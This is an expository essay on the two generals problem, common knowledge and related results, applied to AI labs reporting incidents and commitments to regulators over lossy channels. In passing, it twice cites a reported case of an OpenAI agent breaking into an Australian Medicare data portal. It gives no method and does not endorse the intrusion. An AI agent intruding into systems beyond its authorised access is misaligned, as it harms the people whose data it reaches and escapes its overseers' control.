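# Confirming Shared Records of AI Incidents and Commitments Between Labs and Regulators over Unreliable Channels

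## What it means for two parties to hold the same record

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require labs, the companies that develop large AI models, to report certain incidents involving those models to public authorities. Labs also make promises to regulators about how they will test, guard or release what they build. They send these reports and promises as emails, web forms and attachments, any of which can get lost without the lab knowing. A lab that has sent a report and heard nothing back must then judge what the regulator knows. That judgment determines whether the lab resends the report, whether it believes it has met a legal deadline, and whether it warns anyone else itself.

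Besides the lab and the regulator, the other parties are usually the hospital, company or government agency whose systems or customers the incident affected. They may hear of it from the lab, from the regulator, from both in different words, or from a newspaper.

All these parties need to share records. A record is a stored statement with an identifier, a version and a date, and it is either an incident report or a commitment. An incident report describes something that has happened, and it changes when the investigators learn more. A commitment describes something the lab promises to do, such as giving a regulator two weeks' warning before a release, and it changes when the lab revises it or the two sides renegotiate. People are supposed to act on the current version of a commitment, so an outdated copy does damage for as long as somebody follows it.

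Suppose lab L sends version 1 of incident report 17 to regulator G over a lossy channel, which loses one message in ten without alerting the sender. G answers each report it receives with an acknowledgement, a message confirming receipt, sent over the same channel. After a day, L has received no acknowledgement.

Out of 100 such reports, 10 are lost. Of the 90 that arrive, 9 have their acknowledgement lost. L therefore gets no reply 19 times, and in 9 of those cases, about 47 per cent, G has the report. This assumes that G acknowledges every report it receives. If G acknowledges only half of them, L gets no reply about 60 times in 100, and in 83 per cent of those cases G has the report. So L cannot tell how likely it is that G has an unanswered report without knowing how often G replies. Lecture notes on distributed systems from the University of Cambridge describe the same problem between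 computers. A program that sends a request and gets no response cannot tell whether the other computer received and processed it, and sending it again may cause the work to happen twice, for instance by charging a credit card a second time.

The loss rate of one in ten is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. Ordinary email between working addresses is more reliable. Datamation's *More On Where Your E-Mail Went* reports an old experiment at the University of New South Wales in which slightly more than 1.5 per cent of messages never arrived, spam filtering aside. Unsolicited notices to strangers are far less reliable. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports of security holes in web applications and counted only 2,064 of them, 5.8 per cent, as successfully received. Their result shows that most sent notices can go unreceived, but the figure does not carry over to AI incidents,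 because a regulator that publishes a reporting address is a much more reliable correspondent than the owner of a neglected website.

### How a notice fails

Loss in transit is only the simplest way for report 17 to fail.

- The channel loses it, and G never has it.
- It arrives late, after the deadline or after G has already acted on other information.
- L sends it to the wrong address, perhaps that of an official who has left or an office that handles something else.
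- It reaches an inbox and nobody opens it, as when OpenAI's notice that one of its agents had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal lay for almost 36 hours in a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
- An official reads it and does not pass it on to the people who would have to act.
- Something alters it on the way: a mail filter strips the attachment, a clerk mistypes a date while copying it into a database, an intruder edits it.
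- L finds a mistake and sends version 2, which gets lost. Both sides now hold a genuine report 17, and the two differ.

Several of these cases look the same to L. A lost report and a misdirected one both produce silence, and so does an unopened one unless a mail server sends an automatic confirmation, which may falsely reassure L. In the slides for *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock (2018) traces what happens to security notices after they are sent. A message may bounce or disappear, perhaps into a spam folder, and a recipient who opens it may not read the full report or fix the fault. In the earlier experiment by Stock and colleagues, owners who read the report resolved the problem in only about 40 per cent of cases. An acknowledgement therefore confirms only that the message has reached a particular stage, and L may need confirmation that an investigator has read the report as well as that the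 server has received it.

The altered report and the lost correction are worse, because neither leaves L without a reply. G replies "report 17 received", L files the reply, and both assume their records match.

### Identical text, knowledge of it, and truth

Suppose report 17 does arrive and an official at G reads it. People would then say that L and G "agree", which can mean at least four things.

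In the plainest sense, two parties hold the same record when their copies have identical text. They can check this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. With the hash functions now considered secure, nobody can in practice construct a second document with the same hash. The lab can read the hash of its copy over the telephone, and the regulator can compare it with the hash of the copy that came by email. Re-saving a document in another format also changes the hash, even if every word stays the same. A matching hash doesn't show who wrote the document, when they wrote it, or whether any of it is true.

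Two parties can hold identical text without either knowing that the other does. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the usual definition of knowing. A party knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the party cannot tell apart from the actual one, based only on what it started with and what it has since observed. If a lab, L, sends a report to a regulator, G, and receives no acknowledgement, L cannot tell whether the report or the acknowledgement was lost. G has the report only in the second case, so L does not know that G has it, even if G does.

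A fact is mutual knowledge when every party knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. For report 17, L and G have mutual knowledge that both hold version 1 when each knows that the other holds it too.

Common knowledge is a stronger condition, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students reach common knowledge when one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late. Halpern and Moses write E for "everyone knows", E² for "everyone knows that everyone knows", and C for common knowledge, where E, E², E³ and so on all hold.

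Each message that gets through carries L and G up by at most one rung, as follows.

| Message that arrives | What becomes true | What its sender still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| L's report 17, version 1 | G knows of the incident | whether G has the report |
| G's acknowledgement | L knows that G knows | whether L has the acknowledgement |
| L's answer to the acknowledgement | G knows that L knows that G knows | whether G has the answer |

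In the middle row, the acknowledgement has arrived, so L knows that both sides hold version 1. G has known this since it opened the report, because L wrote it. The two therefore have mutual knowledge after two successful messages. Only L can tell that they have it, because G does not know whether its acknowledgement arrived. The third message removes G's doubt and establishes E², but L does not know whether that message arrived. No finite number of further messages over such a channel establishes C.

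People care about the upper rungs even in ordinary life. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's evening gown and says that it was his fault. He already knows this, and her glare tells him that she knows it too, but he wants her to know that he knows. For simply filing a report, "L knows that G knows" is normally enough. Higher rungs begin to matter when the two have to act together, for example by publishing a warning at the same hour, and neither is willing to go first.

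How a message is addressed also affects what each recipient knows about the others. Geurts (2024) compares a woman who emails two men separately to say she will be in town with one who sends a single message addressed to both. The men get the same information either way, but only the joint message makes it common ground between them. A lab writing to two regulators could likewise put both addresses on one email. Geurts assumes that the message arrives, so the gain is smaller over a lossy channel, where each regulator sees the other's name on the list but cannot tell whether the other's copy came. Halpern and Moses note that if the parties' knowledge consists of the contents of a memory they all share, then whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. A single store that L and G both read would come close to this, provided that each actually reads it and can rely on the other to do so.

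Two parties can hold the same record even if it is false. L and G may have the same bytes on file, with every acknowledgement in order, and still disagree about what happened. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, nobody can know something false, so if report 17 gives the wrong cause for the incident, L and G can at most know that L reported this cause. Records can also differ when they describe the same facts. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the Australian incident to 18 June, while the magazine's later timeline puts it on 19 June, between four and five in the morning Australian time. Both dates can be right, since it was still 18 June in California, but a clerk who compared two such records field by field would report a conflict.

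### Dishonest parties, crashed parties and lost messages

So far L and G have been honest and responsive, and the only problems have come from the channel and minor office mistakes. Distributed computing, the branch of computer science that deals with machines cooperating by message, treats failures of the parties separately from failures of the channel, and it is easy to misapply a result about one to the other. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), Schneider counts a component as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. An office's specification is its procedure, which is to open the inbox daily, log what arrives and answer it.

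A Byzantine fault is the worst case, in which a party may do anything, including telling different parties different things. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* imagines generals besieging a city, some of them traitors. In the running example, suppose L sends version 1 to G but sends a second regulator, H, a text that leaves out the worst finding. When H tells G what it received, G cannot tell whether L sent different texts or H is misquoting L. The same problem arises without bad intent if two departments of the lab send out different drafts by mistake.

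A digital signature is a code attached to a document that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check against the document with a matching public key. If L signs what it sends, H can forward the signed text and G can verify that L issued it. L then cannot plausibly blame H for what the text says, and H cannot make up a version and attribute it to L. According to the University of Cambridge notes, signatures make the problem somewhat easier, but it remains hard. A signed report can still be false, and L's signature is no evidence that G received it.

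A crash fault is simpler. The party stops working and sends nothing more. A lab may close, or a regulator's reporting portal may go down over a holiday. Course slides from the University of Toronto separate crash-stop, where the party never returns, from crash-recovery, where it returns later but may have lost anything it had read and not yet stored. Schneider describes an easier case, the fail-stop failure, in which the other parties can detect that one has stopped. Without such detection, crashes are hard to handle because a stopped regulator and a slow one look alike from outside. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that if there is no limit on how slow a party or a message may be, any procedure for getting the working parties to agree on one decision may run forever, even if only one party fails and no messages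 are lost.

Lost messages are a third problem, which the basic theory of Byzantine faults leaves out. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect the absence of a message. L and G have no such guarantee. Their case is like the two generals problem, in which two commanders send messengers who may be captured on the way. The commanders want the same thing and neither lies nor falls asleep, yet whoever sent the last message does not know whether it arrived.

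## Why no number of messages makes both sides certain

Two commanders are camped on hilltops on either side of a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either one will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. They have no plan beforehand, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. In Halpern and Moses's version, the messenger happens to get through every time, but the commanders still can never arrange the attack, no matter how many times he crosses.

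E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published the problem in a 1975 paper on the design of computer networks. Their version had two groups of gangsters instead of the armies, and Jim Gray changed the gangsters to generals in his 1978 notes on database systems. Computer scientists now call it the two generals problem or the coordinated attack problem. Yemini and Cohen proved in detail in 1979 that it has no solution. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) credits them with the argument that most textbooks repeat.

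For L and G, the equivalent of the attack can be a joint warning. Suppose report 17 describes a fault that other companies' systems share, and L and G want to publish a warning on Friday at noon, but only if both do. If L publishes alone, officials at G will tell callers that they know of no such fault. If G publishes alone, customers will ask L for a repair that it has not released. L and G can arrange this only over the lossy channel.

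### The conditions of the problem

A protocol fixes which messages each party sends and what each party does in the end. *The Two Generals Problem* (Kuhn, 2015) sets out the conditions that a protocol would have to meet. Two parties exchange messages in rounds, and the channel may lose any message. Each party starts with an input of 0 or 1, which represents what it wants at the start, and finishes with an output of 0 or 1, which represents what it does. Here 1 stands for publishing on Friday at noon and 0 for not publishing.

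Both parties are deterministic, so a party with the same input, the same messages received and the same time on its clock always does the same thing. An office that follows a written procedure is deterministic in this sense, and an office that tosses a coin is not. The protocol must then satisfy three requirements:

- **Agreement.** Both parties finish with the same output, whatever the channel loses.
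- **Validity.** If both start with the same input and the channel loses nothing, both finish with that input as their output.
- **Termination.** Both parties reach their output within a limited number of rounds.

Without agreement, L could publish whenever it liked. Without validity, L and G could adopt the rule that neither ever publishes, which satisfies agreement. Without termination, they could keep confirming each other's confirmations until long after Friday. Validity is a weak condition once the channel has lost a message, since the parties may then either publish or not, as long as both do the same.

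Halpern and Moses use a different form of validity, in which neither general attacks if no message gets through. This suits L and G well, because G is very unlikely to publish a warning about an incident nobody has told it about.

The problem leaves out much that makes real cooperation hard, since both parties are honest and awake, their clocks agree, and they want the same result. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, describes the generals as one team playing against nature, which controls the messenger. One could assign them a high payoff if both attack, a lower one if neither does, and the lowest if only one does, but he thinks this would raise no new issues.

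### Removing the messages one at a time

A run is one complete course of events under a protocol. Suppose that some protocol meets all the conditions and has a run in which both parties act. *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures* (Almeida, 2013) shows how the proof uses termination. Both parties must have decided within some number of rounds, so only the finitely many messages up to that point matter.

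1. Take the last message that arrived. Consider a second run that is the same up to that point, but in which the channel loses this message and everything sent after it.
2. The sender of that message has received exactly the same messages in both runs, so it cannot tell them apart. Being deterministic, it acts in the second run too.
3. By agreement, the other party must also act in the second run, although the message never came.
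4. The second run is therefore one in which both act and one message fewer arrives. Go back to step 1 and start from this run.
5. After finitely many repetitions, no message arrives at all and both parties still act, which violates validity in the form that Halpern and Moses use.

In an exchange of three messages, L sends G report 17 with a proposal to publish on Friday at noon, G replies that it agrees, and L replies that G's agreement has arrived. A natural rule is that L publishes once it has G's agreement and G publishes once it has L's final reply. If the channel loses the final reply, L publishes alone. If G instead publishes without waiting for the final reply, that reply has no purpose, and G publishes alone whenever its agreement gets lost. The table shows that every other rule that makes both publish when all three messages arrive also fails.

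| Messages that arrive | Who sees no difference from the row above | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, agreement, final reply | | Both publish, by assumption |
| Proposal, agreement | L, which sent the final reply | L publishes, so G must too |
| Proposal | G, which sent the agreement | G publishes, so L must too |
| None | L, which sent the proposal | L publishes, so G must too |

In the bottom row, G publishes a warning about an incident it has never heard of, at an hour that nobody has told it.

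The proof still holds if a party reacts to a missing message, for instance by sending a reminder, because the channel can lose the reminder too and the proof needs only one possible run in which that happens. If two messages cross in transit, the proof removes one and then the other. Kuhn adds that the result extends without much difficulty to more than two parties, and that it needs no fixed limit on the number of rounds as long as the parties decide in finite time.

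Kuhn's own validity requirement takes longer to contradict because it applies only when every message arrives. He starts from a run in which neither party wants to publish and every message arrives, so neither publishes. Removing the messages one at a time leads to a run in which nothing arrives and still neither publishes. He then changes L's input so that L wants to publish. G cannot notice the change because it has received nothing, so it still does not publish, and by agreement L does not either. He changes G's input in the same way, which L cannot notice, so again neither publishes. Finally, he restores the messages one at a time, reversing the earlier removal. At the end both parties want to publish and every message arrives, but neither publishes, which validity forbids.

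The proof rules out a guarantee of success, but L and G can still succeed on a given Friday. With the natural rule and a channel that loses one message in ten, all three messages arrive about 73 times in 100, and both then publish as planned. The generals in the story insist on a guarantee, so they never attack, even on a night when every message arrives.

### What the parties would have to know

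Removing messages shows that every protocol fails, but it explains little about what the parties lack. Halpern and Moses quote Yemini and Cohen's complaint that without formal tools "proving protocols correct (or impossible) is a difficult and cumbersome art". Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of knowledge. Each message that gets through adds at most one level of knowledge, such as "L knows that G knows", as the report and its acknowledgements did earlier. To guarantee that they act together, the parties need all the levels at once.

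In their notation, φ stands for any statement, such as "L wants to publish on Friday", K_L φ means "L knows φ", and K_G φ means "G knows φ". The E in the earlier ladder is E φ = K_L φ ∧ K_G φ, where ∧ means "and". Eᵏ φ repeats "both know that" k times, and C φ, common knowledge, is E φ ∧ E² φ ∧ E³ φ ∧ … without end.

Let ψ be the statement "L and G are both publishing", and read → as "if … then". The first result of Halpern and Moses is that under any correct protocol

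ψ → C ψ

so that whenever the two publish together, it is common knowledge that they are doing so. To see why, take a moment at which both are publishing. Now consider any other situation that L could not tell apart from this one. L is deterministic, so it publishes there as well, and since the protocol is correct, so does G. Thus ψ is true in every situation that L considers possible, which is what it means for L to know ψ. The same argument applies to G, and the two together give ψ → E ψ.

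This implication is true at every moment of every run, so both parties know it. If both know ψ, they also know that both know ψ, which is E² ψ. Repeating the step gives E³ ψ and every later level. Halpern and Moses call this the induction rule: if φ → E φ is true throughout a system, so is φ → C φ.

The second result concerns systems in which communication is not guaranteed, meaning that they meet two conditions. First, at any moment it must be possible that no further message will ever arrive. Second, a party that has received nothing for some time must consider it possible that nobody else has received anything in that time either. L is in this position whenever it waits for an acknowledgement.

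Let r be any run, and let r⁻ be a run with the same starting conditions and the same clock readings in which no message arrives up to time t. Halpern and Moses prove that, for every statement φ,

C φ is true in r at time t if and only if C φ is true in r⁻ at time t.

Messages over such a channel never make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. The proof again removes the last message to arrive. If C φ is true, each party knows it is true, so either party's observations alone determine whether C φ is true. Losing the last message doesn't change what its sender has observed, so it doesn't change whether C φ is true. The same step is repeated until no messages remain.

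If no message arrives, L and G do not publish the joint warning, so ψ is false and C ψ is false too, since nobody can know something false. By the second result, C ψ is therefore false in every run, however many messages arrive. But by the first result, L and G can publish together only if C ψ holds, so under any correct protocol they never publish. Halpern also concludes that, over such a channel, it can never become common knowledge that any message has arrived.

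L and G can reach any finite level of mutual knowledge. If the first k messages all arrive, they reach Eᵏ φ for the statement "L wants to publish", because L knows its own wish without being told. For the statement "both hold version 1", they reach only Eᵏ⁻¹ φ. But no finite k is enough for the joint warning.

Some facts become common knowledge without any messages. As Halpern and Moses point out, if L and G read the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. L and G could use this by agreeing, before any incident, to publish their lists of known faults at noon on the first Monday of each month. The arrangement works because it goes ahead even if every later message is lost. For the same reason, they cannot use it to respond to something that only one of them has learnt since.

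Fagin and colleagues argue that common knowledge is unattainable here because the two parties have no way to change together. A fact cannot be common knowledge for L while it is not yet common knowledge for G, so both must gain it at the same moment. A message that arrives at an uncertain time, or perhaps not at all, changes one party before the other. Fagin and colleagues reject the explanation that the obstacle is the infinite definition, which would require an office to work through infinitely many statements about who knows what. They cite a result by Fischer and Immerman that if each party can be in only finitely many states, C φ is equivalent to Eᵏ φ for some sufficiently large k. The impossibility applies to such parties too, so for them some finite level is already unattainable.

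### Delay without loss

Now suppose that the channel never loses a message but may take any length of time to deliver it. L and G are no better off at noon on Friday, because they can't yet tell a message that will arrive on Saturday from a lost one. Halpern and Moses show that their second result still holds, with almost no change to the proof. The proof depends on what a waiting party must consider possible, and a party that has heard nothing must still allow that none of its recent messages has arrived yet, even though all of them eventually will.

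If a regulator's staff always clear its mailbox eventually, but not by any guaranteed date, the mailbox is as useless for arranging a joint action at a set hour as one that may lose messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem also depends on the lack of a time limit, but it concerns a party that may crash.

A known time limit changes the result. Suppose that L and G use the same clock, that every message arrives within 24 hours, and that this guarantee is common knowledge between them. On Monday at nine, L sends report 17 with the words "sent on Monday at nine". On Tuesday at nine, it becomes common knowledge, without an acknowledgement, that L sent the report and that G has it. G may have received it on Monday afternoon, but both know that it must have arrived by Tuesday at nine, and both can see on the clock when that time comes. They can then publish together on Friday.

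The sending time is essential. Halpern and Moses analyze the case without it for two processors called R2 and D2. The same reasoning applies to L and G if an undated report can arrive either at once or after exactly 24 hours.

- On Tuesday at nine, L knows that G has the report.
- G does not know when L sent it. For all G can tell, the report came instantly, in which case L will not be sure of its arrival until 24 hours after G received it.
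- L, in turn, must allow that G received it only on Tuesday at nine. So L has to wait until Wednesday at nine before it knows that G knows that L knows that G has the report.

Each further level of "L knows that G knows" takes another day, so after k days the parties have k levels, and they never have all of them. Fagin and colleagues note that the parties would still need infinitely many steps even if the limit were one nanosecond. A long delay does not by itself prevent common knowledge. If every message took exactly 24 hours and both parties knew this, even an undated report would be common knowledge one day after L sent it.

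Emails normally carry their sending time, and two offices can easily keep their clocks within a minute of each other. Guaranteed delivery is much harder to get. The guarantee would also have to cover the time until someone reads the message, because a report that reaches a mailbox on Monday but isn't read until Thursday has not informed G within 24 hours.

Strictly speaking, even a guarantee of this kind does not produce common knowledge, because no two real clocks agree perfectly. Halpern and Moses prove that common knowledge can be neither gained nor lost when there is any uncertainty, however small, about the exact timing of events. By that standard, the students who hear aloud that the instructor will be late do not have common knowledge of it, since each may hear the words at a slightly different moment. Fagin and colleagues suggest measuring time in coarser units or asking for less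 exact coordination. Either is reasonable for L and G, who need both warnings to appear at noon but can accept a gap of a few seconds between them.

### Ways around the proof

Sending more copies, the usual first proposal, makes disagreement less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose L sends its proposal three times and publishes on Friday whatever happens, while G publishes if at least one copy arrives. If the channel loses one message in ten and losses are independent, all three copies are lost about once in 1,000 attempts, and L then publishes alone. That is good enough for many purposes, although it ensures only that L and G will nearly always agree. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that such a protocol is easy to devise under suitable assumptions about probability, and protocols that use random numbers also allow a small chance of disagreement.

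The figure of one in 1,000 assumes that each copy is lost independently of the others. Three copies sent to the address of an official who has left will all fail. Halpern gives a similar reason for leaving probabilities out of the original problem, noting that real networks often lose messages because of congestion and that the probability of congestion is extremely hard to determine.

The proof covers exchanges of every length, so it still applies if the parties add a confirmation of the confirmation. The extra message does change how often things go wrong, but not in a helpful way. Suppose L and G take turns sending messages, and each replies only if the previous message arrives. Each party publishes if it receives the last message it expects, and a party that expects none publishes anyway. If the channel loses one message in ten and neither party resends anything, the results are as follows.

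| Messages in the exchange | Both publish | Only one publishes | Neither publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 8.1% | 19% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 3.9% | 61.3% |

If every message except the last arrives, only one party publishes its warning. This happens somewhat less often in longer exchanges, mainly because more of them break off early, with no warning published. With ten messages, L or G still publishes alone about once in 26 attempts, and both publish only about one time in three.

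A better channel can make both sides certain only if it changes which failures are possible. Cutting losses from one in ten to one in a million makes failure very rare, but the theorem still applies because the channel can still lose any message. Even a channel that loses nothing leaves L and G uncertain if there is no limit on how long delivery can take. They can be certain only if delivery within a known time is guaranteed, they share a clock, and their messages are dated.

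A telephone call comes closer to certainty than email, because the delay is tiny and both sides soon notice if the line goes dead. But the line can fail as G's official says "agreed", and the official then does not know whether L heard it.

L and G might also give up the common hour and require only that if one of them publishes, the other eventually does too. Halpern and Moses prove that if a protocol guarantees even this over a lossy channel, and neither party acts when no message gets through, then neither party ever acts. The channel may lose every message from some point on, so one party could publish and the other might never follow. The guarantee is possible over a slow channel that eventually delivers every message. L can publish on Friday and send G a notice, and G can publish on the day it arrives.

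## How much assurance is attainable, and which tasks need more

The two generals fail because they have to act at the same moment and cannot take the attack back. Most of what a lab and a regulator do together is less demanding. To end up with the same record on file, L only has to keep sending report 17 until an acknowledgement comes, and G only has to acknowledge every copy that arrives. This works on any channel that is fair in Halpern's sense, meaning that a message sent infinitely often eventually arrives. A copy of the report will then get through, and so will an acknowledgement, after which L can stop. G never becomes certain that L has the acknowledgement, but it doesn't need to be, because it already has the report.

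This is consistent with the result that, over a lossy channel, L and G cannot even guarantee that if one publishes, the other eventually will. That result concerns a channel that may lose every message from some point on, which makes resending useless. The mailbox of an official who has left is such a channel, while a network that drops one message in ten is fair. If the network loses one in ten in each direction, each attempt has an 81% chance of bringing back an acknowledgement, so L needs about 1.2 attempts on average.

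Some tasks that labs and regulators share need only this much, and others need common knowledge.

| Task | What has to come about | Is common knowledge necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a report | G holds L's current version | No |
| Starting a statutory clock | Both can work out the same starting date | No, if one party's observation fixes the date |
| Publishing at an agreed hour | Both publish at that hour, or neither does | Yes |
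| Pausing training jointly | Both labs stop | Only if neither will stop first |

A statutory clock can start without any agreement between the parties. If a rule gives L fifteen days from the moment it learns of an incident, the clock starts before L sends anything. If a rule gives G thirty days from receipt, G knows the date at once and L learns it from a dated acknowledgement, however late that arrives. A rule that started the clock "when both parties know that both have the report" would work badly, because that happens when G's acknowledgement reaches L, and G cannot see when it does.

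For a joint pause, suppose L wants to stop a training run together with another lab, M. If L is willing to stop first, it can do so and keep writing to M until M replies, and over a fair channel M will get the message. If each lab refuses to stop until it is sure that the other is stopping too, they are in the generals' position. Unlike a published warning, though, a pause can end, so a lab that stops first and finds itself alone loses some days of training and can then resume. (Whether M has really stopped is a separate question, and reliable delivery does not answer it.)

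### Common knowledge with a tolerance

Between a filed report and a simultaneous action lie tasks that allow some slack. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge for them. They start by describing common knowledge as a state X that satisfies

X ≡ E(φ ∧ X)

where ≡ means "is true exactly when". In this state everyone knows φ and also knows that the state itself holds. Several states satisfy the equation, and common knowledge is the weakest of them, the one that all the others imply. Replacing E, "everyone knows", with something less strict gives a weaker form of common knowledge.

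| Form | What replaces "everyone knows" | What the channel must provide | What the parties can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an interval | Each party knows at some point in an interval of fixed length around the present | Every message reaches everyone, at times no further apart than that interval | Act within that interval of each other |
| Eventual | Each party knows at some time or other | Every message arrives eventually | All act sooner or later |
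| Timestamped | Each party knows when its own clock shows time T | Every message arrives within a known time, and the clocks differ by a known amount at most | Each act when its own clock shows T |

L and G never gain common knowledge that L sent the undated report, which arrives either at once or after exactly 24 hours. But from the moment L sends it, they have common knowledge within a 24-hour interval. This is enough for them to publish warnings at most a day apart, if L publishes when it sends the report and G publishes when it receives it.

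For the timestamped form, suppose delivery takes at most 24 hours and the two clocks differ by at most five minutes. L writes that it is sending the report at 9:00 on Monday by its own clock, and that G will have it by 9:05 on Tuesday on both clocks. When each clock shows that time on Tuesday, its owner knows that L sent the report and that the other party will know this when its own clock shows the same time. If L and G both act at that clock time, how close together they act depends on the clocks. For example, an office in San Francisco and one in Brussels that both act at noon local time will usually act nine hours apart. With identical clocks, the timestamped form is ordinary common knowledge, and with a five-minute difference it is common knowledge within five minutes. If it is certain only that each clock will show that time at some point, it is only eventual common knowledge.

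Allowing a gap between the two warnings makes up for uncertain delivery times, but not for a channel that may lose every message. Halpern and Moses prove that if a fact never becomes common knowledge within an interval when no messages arrive, it never does when messages arrive either, and the same holds for eventual common knowledge. L and G therefore gain nothing over such a channel by allowing an hour, or a month, between their warnings. If the channel is slow but delivers every message, they can have eventual common knowledge, though still with no fixed limit on the gap between their warnings.

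A long exchange of confirmations does not get around this. Halpern and Moses imagine generals who acknowledge each other's messages forever, with every messenger arriving. Every finite chain of "everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know" then holds, but the generals still lack eventual common knowledge of the wish to attack.

L and G can coordinate one thing over a lossy channel, their response to its failures. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, two parties with identical clocks send each other "OK" at regular times, and each keeps sending only as long as it has received every "OK" due so far. Suppose L and G do this every morning, and one of G's messages fails to reach L within a day. L notices the next morning and sends nothing, so G notices a morning later at the latest. Both can then switch to the telephone, at most a day apart. The impossibility result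 does not apply because it concerns actions that the parties do not take when no messages arrive, and here silence triggers the action. This scheme produces many false alarms. If the channel loses one message in ten, at least one of the day's two messages goes missing on 19 days in 100.

### Losses by design and losses by chance

Every fixed rule for the joint warning has some pattern of losses that makes one party publish alone. Varghese and Lynch (1992), in *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, let the parties draw random numbers and asked how rare disagreement can become. Their adversary knows the procedure but cannot see the random numbers, and decides in advance what each party wants and which messages the channel loses.

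*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) restates the procedure in terms of knowledge. With ten rounds, L and G would proceed as follows.

1. L draws a secret number k between 1 and 10, each equally likely, and includes it in all its messages.
2. In every round, each party sends the other everything it knows.
3. Each party keeps a level, which starts at 0. On learning that the other has reached level n, it moves up to n + 1.
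4. After the tenth round, a party publishes if it knows k, knows that both want to publish, and has a level of at least k.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that each level corresponds to a depth of mutual knowledge. A party at level 1 knows what both parties want, a party at level 2 also knows that both know it, and so on. The levels of L and G never differ by more than one. If every message arrives, both reach level 10 and publish whatever k is. Suppose the adversary cuts the channel when L is at level 3 and G is at level 2. Both publish if k is 1 or 2, neither publishes if k is 4 or more, and L publishes alone if k is 3. Wherever the adversary cuts the channel, it has a one in ten chance of causing only one party to publish.

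With R rounds, the worst-case chance of disagreement is thus 1/R. Varghese and Lynch also showed that no procedure can get this below 1/(R + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum have now raised that limit to 1/R, which closes the gap. Their argument again compares runs that a party cannot tell apart. A party must publish with probability 0 if no message arrives, and with probability 1 if every message arrives and both parties want to publish. A chain of runs connects these two cases. A party publishes with the same probability in runs it cannot distinguish, and within any one run the two parties' probabilities can differ by no more than the permitted chance of disagreement. The probability therefore rises from 0 to 1 in R steps, none larger than that chance, so the chance is at least 1/R.

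By this measure, L and G need 1,000 rounds against the adversary to reduce the danger to one in 1,000. In the earlier example with independent losses, L achieved the same level by sending three copies of its proposal and publishing regardless. With n copies the danger is 10⁻ⁿ, so ten copies reduce it to one in ten billion, while ten rounds against the adversary reduce it only to one in ten.

The figures differ because 10⁻ⁿ is an average over everything the channel might do, and random losses very rarely destroy all n copies. An adversary can choose to destroy them all, and L then publishes alone with certainty, however many copies it sent. In Varghese and Lynch's procedure, the randomness is in the secret number instead of the channel, and a number with only R possible values cannot reduce the risk below 1/R.

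Most office failures fall between these cases. Nobody plans them, but one cause often destroys every copy. Suppose that G's address is dead with probability 1 per cent and otherwise loses one message in ten. If L sends three copies, all of them fail about 1.1 per cent of the time, and if L sends ten, about 1.0 per cent. After the first few copies, L therefore gains more from trying a second address than from sending again. A limit on what the adversary can do may also matter a great deal. If at least one message arrives in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower bound falls to a constant times 3⁻ᴿ. For ten rounds, 3⁻ᴿ is about one in 59,000, although a lower bound does not by itself show that any procedure achieves that figure.

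### Why confirmations can stop rational parties from acting

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even parties who weigh risks against benefits may refuse a small risk, as the generals would, despite many successful confirmations.

Here is a version of his game for L and G, with payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic. On half of all days there is a fault that deserves a joint warning, and only L can see whether there is one. If there is, L's computer automatically notifies G's, G's confirms, L's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. The channel loses one message in ten. Each party sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then decides whether to publish. Each gains 1 if they publish together about a real fault. A party that publishes alone, or warns of a fault that does not exist, loses 2. A party that stays silent gets 0.

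A party should then publish only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to publish. The table shows the reasoning, starting from the lowest message count.

| What the party has seen | What it must consider | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|
| L sees no fault | Publishing costs 2 in any case | Silence |
| G has received nothing | There is no fault, with probability 91% | Silence |
| L has sent one message and had no answer | G received nothing, with probability 53%, and stays silent | Silence |
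| G has sent one confirmation and had no answer | L never got it, with probability 53%, and stays silent | Silence |
| L has sent two messages and had no answer to the second | G never got the second, with probability 53%, and stays silent | Silence |

The 53 per cent is 10 cases out of 19, as in the example of the missing acknowledgement. Even if the other party publishes in the remaining 9 cases, the expected payoff from publishing is 9/19 × 1 − 10/19 × 2, or about −0.58. The same argument applies to every higher message count. So even if L and G have exchanged twenty messages, and each knows that the other knows of the fault, and so on through many levels, neither publishes.

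A more reliable network does not help. If the channel loses only one message in a million, the computers exchange about a million messages on average, but the exchange still ends when a message is lost. Each party's last message still goes unanswered, and each must still put the chance that its own last message was the one lost at slightly more than half.

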